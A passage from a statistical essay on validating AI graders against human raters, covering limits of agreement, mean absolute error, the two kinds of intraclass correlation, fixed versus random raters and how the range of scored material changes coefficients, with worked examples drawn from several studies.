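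The two anchors also fix only the ends of the scale. Six judges that all gave 80% to answers worth 50% could pass both tests and have an ICC close to 1. This error would matter because most pass marks lie in that middle range. Anchoring the middle would require partly correct answers with known scores, and for most open-ended questions someone would have to pay human examiners to mark them.

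## The view that no single coefficient is enough

Many researchers report several measures, each meant to detect a different fault in a rater, because a single coefficient can't show which fault the rater has. The best-known argument for looking beyond a coefficient comes from medicine, where a doctor who replaces one instrument with another needs to know how far apart their readings could be.

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, called the use of correlation to assess agreement misleading. Two methods that measure the same thing will almost always correlate, because both respond to the same differences between patients. *Is intra-bladder pressure measurement a reliable indicator for raised intra-abdominal pressure?* quotes Bland and Altman's remark that it "would be amazing" if two such methods didn't correlate.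 A correlation also has no units, so a doctor can't use it to find out whether a new blood-pressure monitor might differ from the old one by 5 units or by 30.

### The mean difference and the limits of agreement

Bland and Altman worked with the differences between paired readings. For an automated rater, this means subtracting the human's score from the AI's for each target. The average of these differences is the offset, with a sign that shows whether the AI is lenient or harsh. Their standard deviation measures how much the gap varies from one target to another. The two combine into the limits of agreement:

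limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so about 95% of the differences should lie between the limits. For the four raters in the worked example, the results are:

| Rater | AI score minus human score | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
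| A (offset) | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 to 3 |
| B (compressed) | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1 | 0 | 0.79 | −1.55 to 1.55 |
| C (curved) | −1, −1, −1, −1, 4 | 0 | 2.24 | −4.38 to 4.38 |
| D (noisy) | 1, −1, 0, 1, −1 | 0 | 1 | −1.96 to 1.96 |

A user can see from the limits that rater A is always 3 points too high, while rater D may be about 2 points off in either direction.

The method has become standard in medicine. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found that 85% of the agreement studies it covered used the method. But the review notes that the limits assume the differences have the same mean and standard deviation throughout the range of scores and are roughly normal. Rater C's differences meet neither assumption, so its limits allow for scores more than 4 points too low, even though it never scores an answer more than 1 point too low.

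Bland and Altman proposed checking the assumptions with a plot of each difference against the average of the two scores. Rater D's differences scatter around zero, while rater B's fall along a downward line, from 1 point too high on the weakest answer to 1 point too low on the strongest. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives an example in which the plot shows overestimates at low values and underestimates at high ones, although the Spearman correlation is .94.

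A slope in the plot doesn't prove that the AI compresses the scale because, as *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* points out, a trend appears whenever the two sets of scores have different variances. The covariance between the difference y − x and the average (x + y)/2 is (s_y² − s_x²)/2, which is zero only if the variances are equal. Random error adds to variance, so if someone compares one expert's noisy scores with the average of ten AI runs, the plot may slope downwards even if the AI spaces the answers correctly.

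### Mean absolute error

The mean absolute error combines the offset and the variation around it in one number, in score points. If there is no offset and the differences are normally distributed, it is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. To compare errors on different scales, researchers can normalize it, usually by dividing it by the range of the scale. If the worked example's scale runs from 0 to 10, rater A has a normalized error of .30 and rater D has one of .08.

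*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, used the normalized error because its four sets of expert-scored material had different scales. The sets were school essays, responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and AI agents' attempts to order DNA from a supplier. Five language models, all now old, graded them with several kinds of prompt. The simplest kind, a single prompt containing the rubric, generally worked best. With it, GPT-4.1 had errors of .134 on the essays, .098 on the harmful requests, .120 on the biology answers and .038 on the DNA task.

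The researchers also compared GPT-4.1 with three people with no special expertise in grading essays. After allowing for differences between individual graders, the model's normalized error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs. A similar comparison on the biology answers favoured the model by 1.5 points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A low mean absolute error doesn't show that a rater can tell good work from bad. In the worked example, a rater that gave all five answers a 4 would have an error of 1.2, lower than rater C's 1.6, even though C puts every answer in the right order.

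Something similar may have happened in the RAND study. When the researchers used software to optimize the prompts, four of the five models had the same error on the DNA task, .188, and the same standard error when compared with a baseline model. Most likely, all four gave every attempt the same score. Yet their error was lower than GPT-4o mini's .214 with another prompt. A correlation would have revealed the problem, because it can't be calculated for a rater whose scores never vary.

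The mean absolute error also has no sign, so Dev and colleagues reported each grader's bias separately.

### The gap between the two ICCs

Reporting two ICCs can also help researchers diagnose a fault. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing ICC(3,1), ICC(2,1) and the older one-way coefficient, instead of following the usual advice to decide first whether the raters are fixed or random and then compute the coefficient that fits. If all three agree to within a few percent, and a test of the ratio JMS/EMS shows no evidence of an offset, the researcher can report the one-way coefficient and say that offsets are negligible. Otherwise, they recommend reporting both ICC(3,1) and ICC(2,1), with their confidence intervals.

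The variance shares explain what the gap measures:

ICC(3,1) / ICC(2,1) = 1 + raters' variance / (targets' variance + residual variance)

For rater A, ICC(3,1) is 1 + 4.5/2.5 = 2.8 times as large as ICC(2,1). The residual variance is in the denominator of that fraction, so the same offset produces a smaller gap between the two ICCs when there is more random error. Liljequist and colleagues simulated this with 20 subjects measured three times, using offsets with a standard deviation half that of the true differences between subjects. ICC(3,1) was on average 22% higher than ICC(2,1) when the random error was also half as large as the true differences, but only 8% higher when it was one and a half times as large. A small gap between two low ICCs is therefore weak evidence that the raters score at the same level.

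In their clinical example, researchers recorded electrical activity in the back muscles of ten people on three days. ICC(3,1) was .720 and ICC(2,1) was .708, and the offset between days was not significant (p = .23). The estimated standard deviations were 7.9 hertz for true differences between people, 4.9 for random error and 1.2 for the offsets. Random error was the main problem and made the method too unreliable for its intended use in diagnosis.

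Reporting Pearson r, ICC(3,1) and ICC(2,1) together separates a difference in spread from a difference in level, because compression shows up as a gap between Pearson r and ICC(3,1) but not as a gap between the two ICCs.

### Five measures for German law exams

*BenGER* gives a reason for each statistic it uses to validate its AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini. The judge scored 45 solutions to law cases from 0 to 100, and three reviewers scored each solution without knowing who or what had written it. People wrote 30 of the solutions, half of them with AI help, and language models wrote the other 15. The table compares the judge with the reviewers' average, and adds limits of agreement worked out from the published means and standard deviations:

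| Measure | What it checks | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson r | Straight-line relation | .76 | .64 |
| Spearman rho | Order | .76 | .49 |
| Mean absolute error | Size of the errors in points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Cohen's kappa | Pass or fail decisions | .60 | .40 |
| Mean difference | Leniency or harshness | −0.01 | −0.47 |
| Limits of agreement | Range of the differences | −26.3 to 26.3 | −32.3 to 31.4 |

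The researchers used ICC(2,1) only to measure the reliability of the human reviewers and tested separately whether the judge could replace one of them.

GPT-5.4-mini's mean difference from the reviewers is close to zero because its large errors cancel out. The limits of agreement imply that the judge could give anything from 34 to 86 to a human-written solution that the reviewers scored 60 on average, and the pass mark is 50.

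Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of five other judges in the study, had the opposite fault on the AI-written solutions. Its scores were 18.2 points too high on average, but their differences from the reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of only 8.4, about half that of GPT-5.4-mini. This resembles the contrast between raters A and D, and suggests that Gemini would be the more accurate judge of these solutions if its offset were subtracted.

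Gemini scored solutions written by people only 6.8 points too high, so subtracting 18.2 points from those scores too would make them about 11 points too low. Without a correction, comparing people with AI systems using Gemini would give the AI systems an 11-point advantage. The samples are small, but this difference is about three times its standard error.

The judges' offsets also affected how many solutions passed. All six judges scored solutions from 12 AI systems, and the judges' pass rates ranged from 58% to 88%. Yet the other five judges ranked the systems almost as GPT-5.4-mini did, with Spearman correlations of .92 to .97. Subtracting each judge's measured offset narrowed the range to 46% to 62%. But an offset estimated from so few solutions can easily overcorrect, and Gemini's pass rate fell from 74% to 46%, the lowest of the six.

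### Inflated scores in mental-health support

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) used both ICCs to compare AI judges with human experts. The study used 1,000 conversations in which someone asked for support, each with one human response and nine from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four AI judges scored every response from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, such as empathy and safety. This gave 70,000 ratings from the experts and up to 70,000 from each judge.

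The AI judges were usually too generous. Across the 28 combinations of judge and quality, the AI's average was higher than the experts' in 26. Some of the results were:

| Judge and quality | ICC(3,1), with 95% confidence interval | ICC(2,1) | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, empathy | .835 (.331 to .891) | .288 | +0.82 |
| GPT-4o, guidance | .849 (.650 to .975) | .475 | +0.77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, empathy | .906 (.429 to .958) | .474 | +0.64 |
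| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, informativeness | .915 (.830 to .972) | .915 | −0.10 |
| o4-mini, safety | .259 (.081 to .703) | .117 | +0.25 |

The two ICCs diverge most for GPT-4o's empathy scores, which would look good on ICC(3,1) alone but poor on ICC(2,1) alone. Together with the mean difference, the two coefficients show that GPT-4o ranked the sources of the responses in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them much too high. For o4-mini's safety scores, both coefficients are low, so removing the offset would not be enough to bring them into line with the experts' scores.

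Badawi and colleagues suggest that calibration can correct systematic bias, but subtracting a constant would work badly for GPT-4o's empathy scores, which average 4.78 out of 5. Subtracting 0.82 would cap the scores at 4.18, yet the experts gave the model LLaMA-3.1-8B an average of 4.36. Because the scale stops at 5, GPT-4o's scores for the best responses are close together, and subtracting the same amount from each can't separate them.

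The confidence intervals are wide because the researchers calculated the ICCs from nine averages instead of the individual scores. They averaged each source's scores over the 1,000 conversations, leaving out each judge's scores for its own responses. The ICCs therefore measure how well a judge compares the sources overall, not how well it scores a single response.

For single responses, the mean squared error is more useful. It equals the squared offset plus the variance of the differences. Claude's informativeness scores had a mean squared error of 0.83 and an offset of only −0.10, so the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The limits of agreement are roughly −1.9 to 1.7 on a five-point scale, even though both ICCs are .915. Claude's scores are therefore good evidence about which model gives more informative answers, but weak evidence about any one answer.

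### Thresholds for automated essay scoring

Educational testing had a rule set with several measures long before language models graded essays. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set separate thresholds for association and for the difference in level:

- Quadratic weighted kappa and Pearson r between machine and human scores should both be at least .70.
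- Agreement between machine and human should be at most .10 lower than agreement between two humans.
- The standardized mean difference, which is the difference between the average scores divided by a standard deviation, should be at most .15. For subgroups of test takers, the limit is .10.

Rater A fails this test despite its perfect correlation, because its offset is 1.9 standard deviations. The AI that failed three extra students in the ten-student exam does not pass either, because its offset is 0.35 standard deviations, although its ICC(2,1) was .94. The separate threshold for the mean difference detects this offset, which barely lowers ICC(2,1).

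But an offset within the threshold can still affect many students. In the large class from the exam example, an offset of 0.15 standard deviations is less than a quarter of a point. If the AI is too harsh by this amount, about 6 more students in every 100 fail.

The rules can also miss compression. Rater B halves the score difference between any two answers, but it has a Pearson r of 1, a quadratic weighted kappa of .80 and no difference in average. It would pass unless the kappa between two human raters was above .90.

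The stricter limit for subgroups matters because offsets in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average, as they did across the three courses in the study by Kim and colleagues.

Later practice has mostly added to these rules. In a 2023 research memorandum, ETS, a large American testing organization, still described quadratic weighted kappa, its change from the kappa between human raters, and the standardized mean difference as the most widely used statistics. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the state's school tests, combined kappa and the standardized mean difference with exact agreement, the share of answers to which both raters give the same score. Newer studies of AI judges add confidence intervals and measures of error in score points, but they don't use common thresholds.

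Williamson and colleagues also treated agreement with human scores as only one of five kinds of evidence. The other four concerned whether the system suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether the results hold across tasks and test forms, and how its use affects different groups.

### Choosing the flattering measure

Reporting many measures gives an author more chances to find a good result. The maker of rater A could advertise a correlation of 1, and the maker of rater D could advertise a mean difference of zero. In the study of clinical communication training, GPT-5.4 ranked first, second or third among the same six sources of ratings, depending on the measure.

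Researchers also have to choose thresholds for reliability. Badawi and colleagues classified a judge's reliability partly by the width of its confidence interval, using cut-offs based on the widths they observed. GPT-4o's empathy scores had a width of .560 and counted as moderately reliable, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's helpfulness scores had a width of .561 and counted as unreliable. Cut-offs set this way also guarantee that some judges will look good compared with the rest, even if none is precise enough to use.

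The usual reply is that researchers should choose the measures and thresholds before they see the results. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods, requires this for limits of agreement, because the method can't determine how wide is too wide. For abdominal pressure, for example, a medical society accepts a new method only if its mean difference from the old one is at most 1 millimetre of mercury and the standard deviation of the differences is at most 2. If the new method fails this test, researchers can't use its correlation with the old one to justify it instead.

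This reply works against selective reporting only if the researchers also decide in advance how to combine the measures. They can require a rater to pass all of them, as Williamson and colleagues did, but a good rater is then more likely to fail by chance. A rater with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests would pass all four only 66% of the time. Real measures overlap, so the drop would normally be smaller. Researchers can instead name one measure as decisive and use the others to diagnose faults. *BenGER* does this with its replacement test, which GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written solutions and failed on AI-written ones.

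## Is an AI rater one fixed instrument or a sample from many?

When GPT-5.4-mini passes a validation test, that result covers one version of one model with one prompt. A school that relies on the result only for that setup is treating the AI as a fixed rater. If the school also wants to rely on the result after a model update or with a reworded rubric, it is treating the AI as a random rater, drawn from a larger population of versions and prompts.

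In 1979, Shrout and Fleiss tied the choice between fixed and random raters to the choice between consistency and absolute agreement. Their ICC(2,1) treats raters as random and measures absolute agreement, while ICC(3,1) treats them as fixed and measures consistency. This pairing makes some sense. Nobody can predict a new rater's offset, so it is reasonable to count offsets as error when the rater will change. If the same rater stays, people can subtract the offset, but students can still fail because of it if nobody does.

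In 1996 McGraw and Wong added the two missing combinations, random raters with consistency and fixed raters with absolute agreement. Their example of the second, which Stata's *icc* manual entry reproduces, compares the IQs of ten mothers with those of the children they gave up for adoption. Mother and child count as fixed raters because they aren't drawn at random from a population of raters. The researchers still wanted a coefficient that reflected the difference between the two averages. When the children averaged 3, 9 or 15 points more than their mothers, ICC(A,1) was .72, .62 and .49 respectively, while ICC(C,1) stayed at .71.

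The table matches the two notations with the settings in Stata and SPSS, two widely used statistics programs. The last column gives the results for the four judges and six targets in the earlier example:

| Raters | Kind of match | Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Stata option | SPSS setting | Four judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Absolute agreement | ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | none (default) | Two-way random, absolute agreement | .29 |
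| Random | Consistency | no label | ICC(C,1) | consistency | Two-way random, consistency | .71 |
| Fixed | Consistency | ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | mixed | Two-way mixed, consistency | .71 |
| Fixed | Absolute agreement | no label | ICC(A,1) | mixed absolute | Two-way mixed, absolute agreement | .29 |

For single ratings, treating the raters as fixed or random doesn't change the coefficient's value. It changes what (JMS − EMS)/n estimates: if the raters are random, how much offsets vary in the population they came from, and if they are fixed, how much offsets vary among these particular raters.

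In Stata, the option "mixed" treats raters as fixed and also changes the default from absolute agreement to consistency. The switch to consistency raises the coefficient for the four judges from .29 to .71, but a user who added only "mixed" might conclude that fixed raters are more reliable.

Average measures need more care because, with fixed raters, the usual formula assumes that no rater favors or penalizes particular targets. Unell and colleagues treat one human and one AI as fixed raters and use ICC(3,k), the average-measure version of ICC(3,1). It describes the mean of the two raters' scores, so a single-rating value of .60 becomes .75. The higher figure applies only if someone will average the two scores.

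### The case for a fixed rater

A school that buys an AI grader wants to know how reliable that particular grader is. It has already chosen the model, prompt and temperature, and the reliability of other models doesn't affect its students. AgreeStat's *Intraclass Correlations under the Mixed Factorial Design*, a handbook chapter, describes a similar case in which a study compares an existing measuring instrument with a new one and nobody is considering a third. The chapter concludes that the raters in such a study must be treated as fixed.

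This is a good argument for treating raters as fixed, but not for using ICC(3,1), which ignores offsets between raters. In one of the chapter's two small examples, the raters are five or six points apart on every subject, yet ICC(3,1) is .97, while ICC(2,1) is .17. In the other, they never differ by more than two points, and ICC(3,1) is .69 and ICC(2,1) is .72. AgreeStat therefore advises researchers to test for a difference in level between raters first, and not to use the fixed-rater design if they find one.

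It also advises researchers to use that design whenever they can, because leaving out the offsets generally gives a higher coefficient. This is a poor reason, since a researcher with fixed raters can also compute ICC(A,1).

### The case for random raters

The opposite view comes from ten Hove and colleagues, who argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed. They give three reasons:

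- The raters in a study are seldom all the people who could have done the job.
- Few studies have the time or money to let every possible rater score every subject.
- An ICC is a tool for generalizing from a sample to a population, and it is unclear what it generalizes to if the raters already are the whole population.

They would treat even raters who rarely change as random. US Supreme Court justices, for example, serve for many years, but the court's membership does change and other candidates exist.

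Cost is a weaker obstacle with AI raters. Sunkavalli had twelve models score all 977 Brazilian essays three times each, which would be impractical with twelve people. The third reason can also be answered. The essays are still a sample even if the rater is not, so a coefficient for one fixed model can generalize to other essays of the same kind.

The first reason is stronger, because hosted models change more often than the Supreme Court does. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays:

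| Change of model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its students' average score would have fallen by about three quarters of a standard deviation with no change in their writing. The Pearson correlation with the human scores would not have revealed the drop, since it was .51 before the change and .53 after it. A school can't always keep using the old version. Sonnet 4 never scored the English essays because its provider restricted access to it partway through the study.

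Someone who regards the rater as fixed can reply that an update creates a new instrument, which needs its own validation. This is reasonable if the school notices the update and acts on it. A small check can help. In Sunkavalli's data, having both versions score the same 20 essays would detect each of the four largest changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change would take about 100 essays.

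The prompt is also one of many that could have been used. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, eleven models kept almost the same order from most lenient to harshest, with a Kendall correlation of .89. With a reworded English rubric, the correlation was only .56, so about 12 of the 55 pairs of models switched order. A measured offset may therefore come from the wording as much as from the model.

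Repeated runs are random draws, but only from one model with one prompt, so they contain no information about other models. Sunkavalli's variance shares imply a reliability of about .91 for two runs of the same model, but an ICC(2,1) of only .60 for two different models. Three runs of one model therefore don't count as three raters. A higher temperature doesn't turn one model into a varied panel either. Changing it from 0 to 0.7 moved each model's average by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

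### Does the distinction matter in practice?

Liljequist and colleagues argue that the fixed-rater and random-rater models are equivalent in a reliability study. The formulas and results are the same, and in their view the term for fixed offsets in ICC(A,1) is effectively an estimate of the variance in a population of offsets. A researcher who calls raters fixed is only stating an intention to keep using them.

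That intention still affects what a result can predict, as one of their own simulations shows. They imagined two research groups, each with three raters from the same population, in which the true ICC(A,1) was .67. The first group's raters happened to have offsets of 1, 6 and −1, which gave that group a true ICC(A,1) of .73. The second group's had offsets of 10, 6 and −10, an unlikely but possible draw, which gave .42. ICC(C,1) was .80 for both. If either group repeated its study with the same raters, it would probably get a similar result, but neither group's ICC(A,1) would reliably predict the result with new raters.

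So the equivalence applies only to computing the coefficient, not to generalizing from it. Validating one pinned version with one prompt supports claims about that setup on similar answers. A claim about language models in general, or about a product as it is updated, needs evidence from several models, versions and prompts.

### One AI and one human are not a sample of two

The random-rater model assumes that all the raters' offsets come from one population. This is hard to believe when the raters include both people and AI systems. In Sunkavalli's study, eleven models scored four sets of English essays, and in all 44 combinations of model and essay set, the model's average score was lower than the two trained humans' average. If humans and models came from one population, the humans would sometimes have been harsher.

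Li and colleagues treat their raters as samples from a broader population of human annotators or model instances, while Badawi and colleagues describe the rater effect as fixed for humans and random for language models. A random effect for humans and a fixed one for models would be easier to defend, since the three experts in Badawi's study stand in for other experts, while each AI judge is a named system. The choice of label did not affect the study's single-rating coefficients.

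*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses a more plausible design. It treats two human raters as a sample of humans, seven AI raters as a sample of AI systems, and rater type (human or AI) as fixed. This separates differences among raters of the same type from differences between the two types, whereas a single coefficient would mix them.

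Most validations have only one AI and one human reference. ICC(2,1) can still describe that pair, as ICC(A,1) described the mothers and children. In a large sample it almost equals Lin's coefficient, which Fang and colleagues describe as a measure for two fixed raters. Rater A's ICC(2,1) of .36 therefore describes rater A's agreement with this human on answers like these. It can't be used to estimate how well another AI would agree with another human.

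### What two raters can show about others

A researcher who wants to generalize to other raters needs to estimate the variance between raters. With k raters, that estimate has k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is only one when there are two raters. Scoring more answers makes the difference between the two raters' averages more precise, but the researcher still has only that one difference from which to estimate the variance.

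For example, suppose an AI averages one point below a human over thousands of answers. The estimated standard deviation of the raters' offsets is then 1/√2, or 0.71 points. If the two were random draws from a normal population, a 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation would run from about 0.3 to 23 points, which is useless on a ten-point scale. The same estimate from more raters would be much more informative:

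| Number of raters | Degrees of freedom | 95% interval for the standard deviation of offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.32 to 22.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.37 to 4.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.44 to 1.7 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.50 to 1.2 |

This uncertainty carries over to ICC(2,1). The interval for ICC(3,1) is fairly simple because it depends only on the ratio BMS/EMS, which researchers can compare with a standard F distribution. ICC(2,1) also includes JMS, so Fleiss and Shrout based an approximate interval on all three mean squares in *Approximate Interval Estimation for a Certain Intraclass Correlation Coefficient*.

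The method compares BMS with a weighted sum of the other two, aJMS + bEMS. If ρ is the estimated ICC(2,1), the weights are a = kρ/(n(1 − ρ)) and b = 1 + (n − 1)a. The weighted sum doesn't follow a standard distribution exactly, so the method gives it an approximate number of degrees of freedom:

v = (aJMS + bEMS)² / [(aJMS)²/(k − 1) + (bEMS)²/((n − 1)(k − 1))]

The confidence limits then come from an F distribution with n − 1 and v degrees of freedom. When the offsets are large, JMS makes up most of the sum and v falls towards k − 1. For the four judges, v is only 4.8, although the residual has 15 degrees of freedom. Their ICC(2,1) of .29 has a 95% interval of .02 to .76, and their ICC(3,1) of .71 has a 95% interval of .34 to .95.

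For rater A and the human, the residual is zero, so v is exactly 1. The interval for the ICC(2,1) of .36 runs from almost 0 to .87. With 500 answers and the same variances and offset, it would still run from almost 0 to .74.

Stata prints the same confidence interval whether the user calls the raters fixed or random. For someone interested only in this AI and this human, that interval can be much too wide, because it allows for other raters with other offsets. Bootstrapping, or resampling, the answers keeps the raters the same. Sunkavalli used this method for the 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient of the twelve models and got a 95% interval of only 212 to 226. That interval applies only to those twelve models and can't be used to predict where a thirteenth would fall.

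### How many raters, and how many answers

Two raters are enough to calculate an ICC, but ten Hove and colleagues advise at least three for an accurate estimate. Even three may be too few. Ionan, Polley and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of confidence interval methods for an intra-class correlation coefficient (ICC)*, simulated studies in which the true absolute-agreement ICC was .70:

| Main source of disagreement | Average width of 95% interval, 3 raters and 48 targets | Average width, 6 raters and 96 targets |
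|---|---|---|
| Offsets | .76 | .52 |
| Random error | .38 | .16 |

An interval .76 wide covers most of the range from 0 to 1. Skewed data also made the intervals less trustworthy. With three raters and strong skew, intervals from the better methods contained the true value only 87% to 93% of the time instead of 95%, and a standard test often failed to detect the skew. In a real study, ten emergency-room staff scored videos of 24 children for risk of aggression. The ICC was .91, and Ionan and colleagues calculated a narrower interval of .85 to .96.

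A panel of six or more AI raters is realistic because adding models and prompts is cheap. Human experts are expensive to add, but a study with only one expert can't show how much experts differ, however many models it includes.

Recent work by Fang and colleagues has also improved the test of whether ICC(2,1) is above zero when there are two raters. The usual F test assumes normally distributed scores. In simulations with no true agreement, the F test should have given a false positive 5% of the time, but with 200 targets the rate was 20% for one heavy-tailed distribution and about 1% for some others. Their alternative repeatedly shuffles one rater's scores and compares the real coefficient with those from the shuffled scores, after dividing each coefficient by an estimate of its standard error. Its false-positive rate stayed between about 4% and 8%.

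An ICC significantly above zero is weak evidence for an automated rater, since a program that gave longer essays higher marks might well achieve it. Testing against a minimum acceptable value is more useful, and Stata can do this. For the four judges, the ICC(2,1) of .29 is not significantly above .20 (p = .32).

The number of answers to score also depends on the aim. AgreeStat describes two ways to choose it in advance, based on either the power of a test (its chance of detecting a given level of reliability) or the width of the confidence interval. If the claim is only about a particular AI and human, scoring more answers will narrow a bootstrap interval as far as the budget allows. For claims about other raters, the money is better spent on adding raters once there are enough answers to measure each rater's offset.

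## How the material that is scored changes the coefficient

The choice of which answers to score affects all four coefficients, because each depends on how large the disagreement between raters is compared with the differences between the answers. A careful rater scoring answers that are nearly alike can therefore get a lower coefficient than a fairly careless rater scoring answers that differ widely.

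The variance shares make the effect easy to calculate. When there is no offset, both ICCs estimate the same quantity:

ICC = target variance / (target variance + error variance)

Suppose an AI and a human both make random errors with a variance of 1. They score the essays of a whole year group, then those of one class, then the shortlist for a prize:

| Essays | Target variance | ICC | ICC(2,1) with a one-point offset |
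|---|---|---|---|
| Whole year group | 9 | 9/10 = .90 | .86 |
| One class | 4 | 4/5 = .80 | .73 |
| Prize shortlist | 0.5 | 0.5/1.5 = .33 | .25 |

The raters are equally accurate in all three groups. If the errors are normally distributed and there is no offset, the raters' scores differ by 1.1 points on average in each group. Pearson r would match the ICCs, and Spearman rho would be .89, .79 and .32. An offset also lowers ICC(2,1) more in a narrow group. A one-point offset reduces it by about 5% for the year group and by 25% for the shortlist.

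### Narrow ranges

The clearest recent case comes from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, which compared groups of six exam questions as well as testing rubrics directly. The last two rows are shares of full marks:

| | No published rubric | One criterion with three or more levels |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,1) among six AI judges | .466 | .953 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest judge | 0.080 | 0.092 |
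| Standard deviation of the answers' average scores | 0.043 | 0.221 |

The judges disagreed slightly less when there was no rubric, even though the ICCs were much lower. They gave all the answers without a rubric nearly the same score, so their disagreement was large relative to the differences between answers. If those scores had been as spread out as the scores given with a rubric, and the disagreement had stayed the same, the ICC would have been about .96.

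The groups contained different questions, and those without a rubric mostly asked for free writing. The language models may have written equally good answers to these, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from bad. Without human scores, nobody can tell which, even by repeating the grading. The judges' scores varied least from run to run in the group without a rubric, because a judge that gives every answer about 85% will probably do so again.

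Human raters have the same problem. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) re-examined a 2018 study's claim that grant reviewers do not agree. The study had asked reviewers to score 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had already funded, and it estimated the reviewers' reliability at zero. A later article cited the study as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

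But funded proposals are roughly the top 18% of submissions. Erosheva and colleagues found reliabilities above .6 in two sets of reviews that covered the full range of submissions, one with 72 proposals and the other with 2,076. When they kept only the best proposals, estimates of zero became likely. They also showed that a study with few reviewers per proposal can produce an estimate of zero even when the true reliability is higher.

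Correlations across whole systems can also fall sharply when the weaker systems are left out. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes results from an annual machine-translation competition, in which the best automatic metrics had correlations with human judgements as high as .9 across all the translation systems. The correlations were much lower among only the best systems, and some were negative among the top four. Chance can easily produce a negative correlation with only four systems, so these results don't show that the metrics gave worse translations higher scores.

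*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) found almost no correlation between GPT-4o's grading and human grading of Japanese answers. The paper attributes this partly to the narrow range of the human scores, since people marked about 25% of the answers correct for every model tested, and partly to having only four questions.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, used simulation to separate the effect of the answers from that of the rater. The study used KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a yes-or-no checklist distinguish between answers. Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72%, the rate measured for Claude Haiku 4.5, and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from .01 to .68 as the differences grew. A judge with a 20% error rate got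 the same value, about .45, as one with a 10% error rate, because the answers it scored varied more in quality.

KR-20 is an extreme case because it doesn't compare raters. On Zhu's real answers, it was .522 for Claude's verdicts and .523 for verdicts known to be correct. An ICC between Claude's verdicts and the correct ones would at least have fallen as Claude made more errors.

### Standardized scores and Kendall's W

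Researchers sometimes try to fix a low ICC by switching to another statistic. In *Benchmarking large language models against human experts in rehabilitation medicine*, Cao, Qu and colleagues (2026) had six specialists score six treatment plans for each of 48 real cases. Five of the plans came from different language models and one came from a medical textbook. Four specialists scored the Chinese versions and two scored the English ones.

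Cao and colleagues standardized the scores before calculating ICC(3,k). They subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores, then divided by the rater's standard deviation. This removed differences in strictness, as intended, but it also made every rater's average zero, so nobody can use the standardized scores to test for an offset.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes compression too. For two raters, ICC(3,1) on standardized scores equals Pearson r. In the worked example, standardizing would raise rater B's ICC(3,1) from .80 to 1, and rater A's ICC(2,1) from .36 to 1. Standardizing would not correct for a narrow range, because it stretches the errors as much as the real differences between plans.

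The researchers added Kendall's W, which measures how similarly raters rank the same things, because an ICC can be low when all the plans are good. For the two English-language specialists, the total score had an ICC of .54 and a W of .69, which the paper calls high. But for two raters W is (1 + rho)/2, so unrelated rankings give a W of .50, and .69 corresponds to a Spearman rho of only .38. The ICC of .54 is for the average of the two raters; for a single rater, it is .37. The two statistics therefore show the same modest agreement on different scales.

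Ranking can't solve the problem in any case. When plans are close in quality, small errors are enough to change their order.

### Easy cases

The opposite mistake is to include targets that any rater could score. Suppose the prize shortlist has 95 essays that average 7 out of 10, and someone adds five blank sheets, which both raters score 0. The target variance rises from 0.5 to 2.8 and the ICC from .33 to .75, although the raters are no better at judging essays. Spearman rho rises only from .32 to about .42, because a blank sheet ranks just one place below the worst essay.

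A validation sample might reasonably include blank answers in the same proportion as a real exam, but we would learn little from the resulting coefficient about how well the AI grades the students who wrote something.

### Pooling different questions

Combining questions with different difficulties or maximum marks can also inflate a coefficient. Here a human and an AI score four answers to each of three questions:

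| Question | Human's scores | AI's scores | Correlation within the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 4 marks | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 0 |
| Worth 8 marks | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 5, 7, 5, 7 | 0 |
| Worth 12 marks | 9, 9, 11, 11 | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 |

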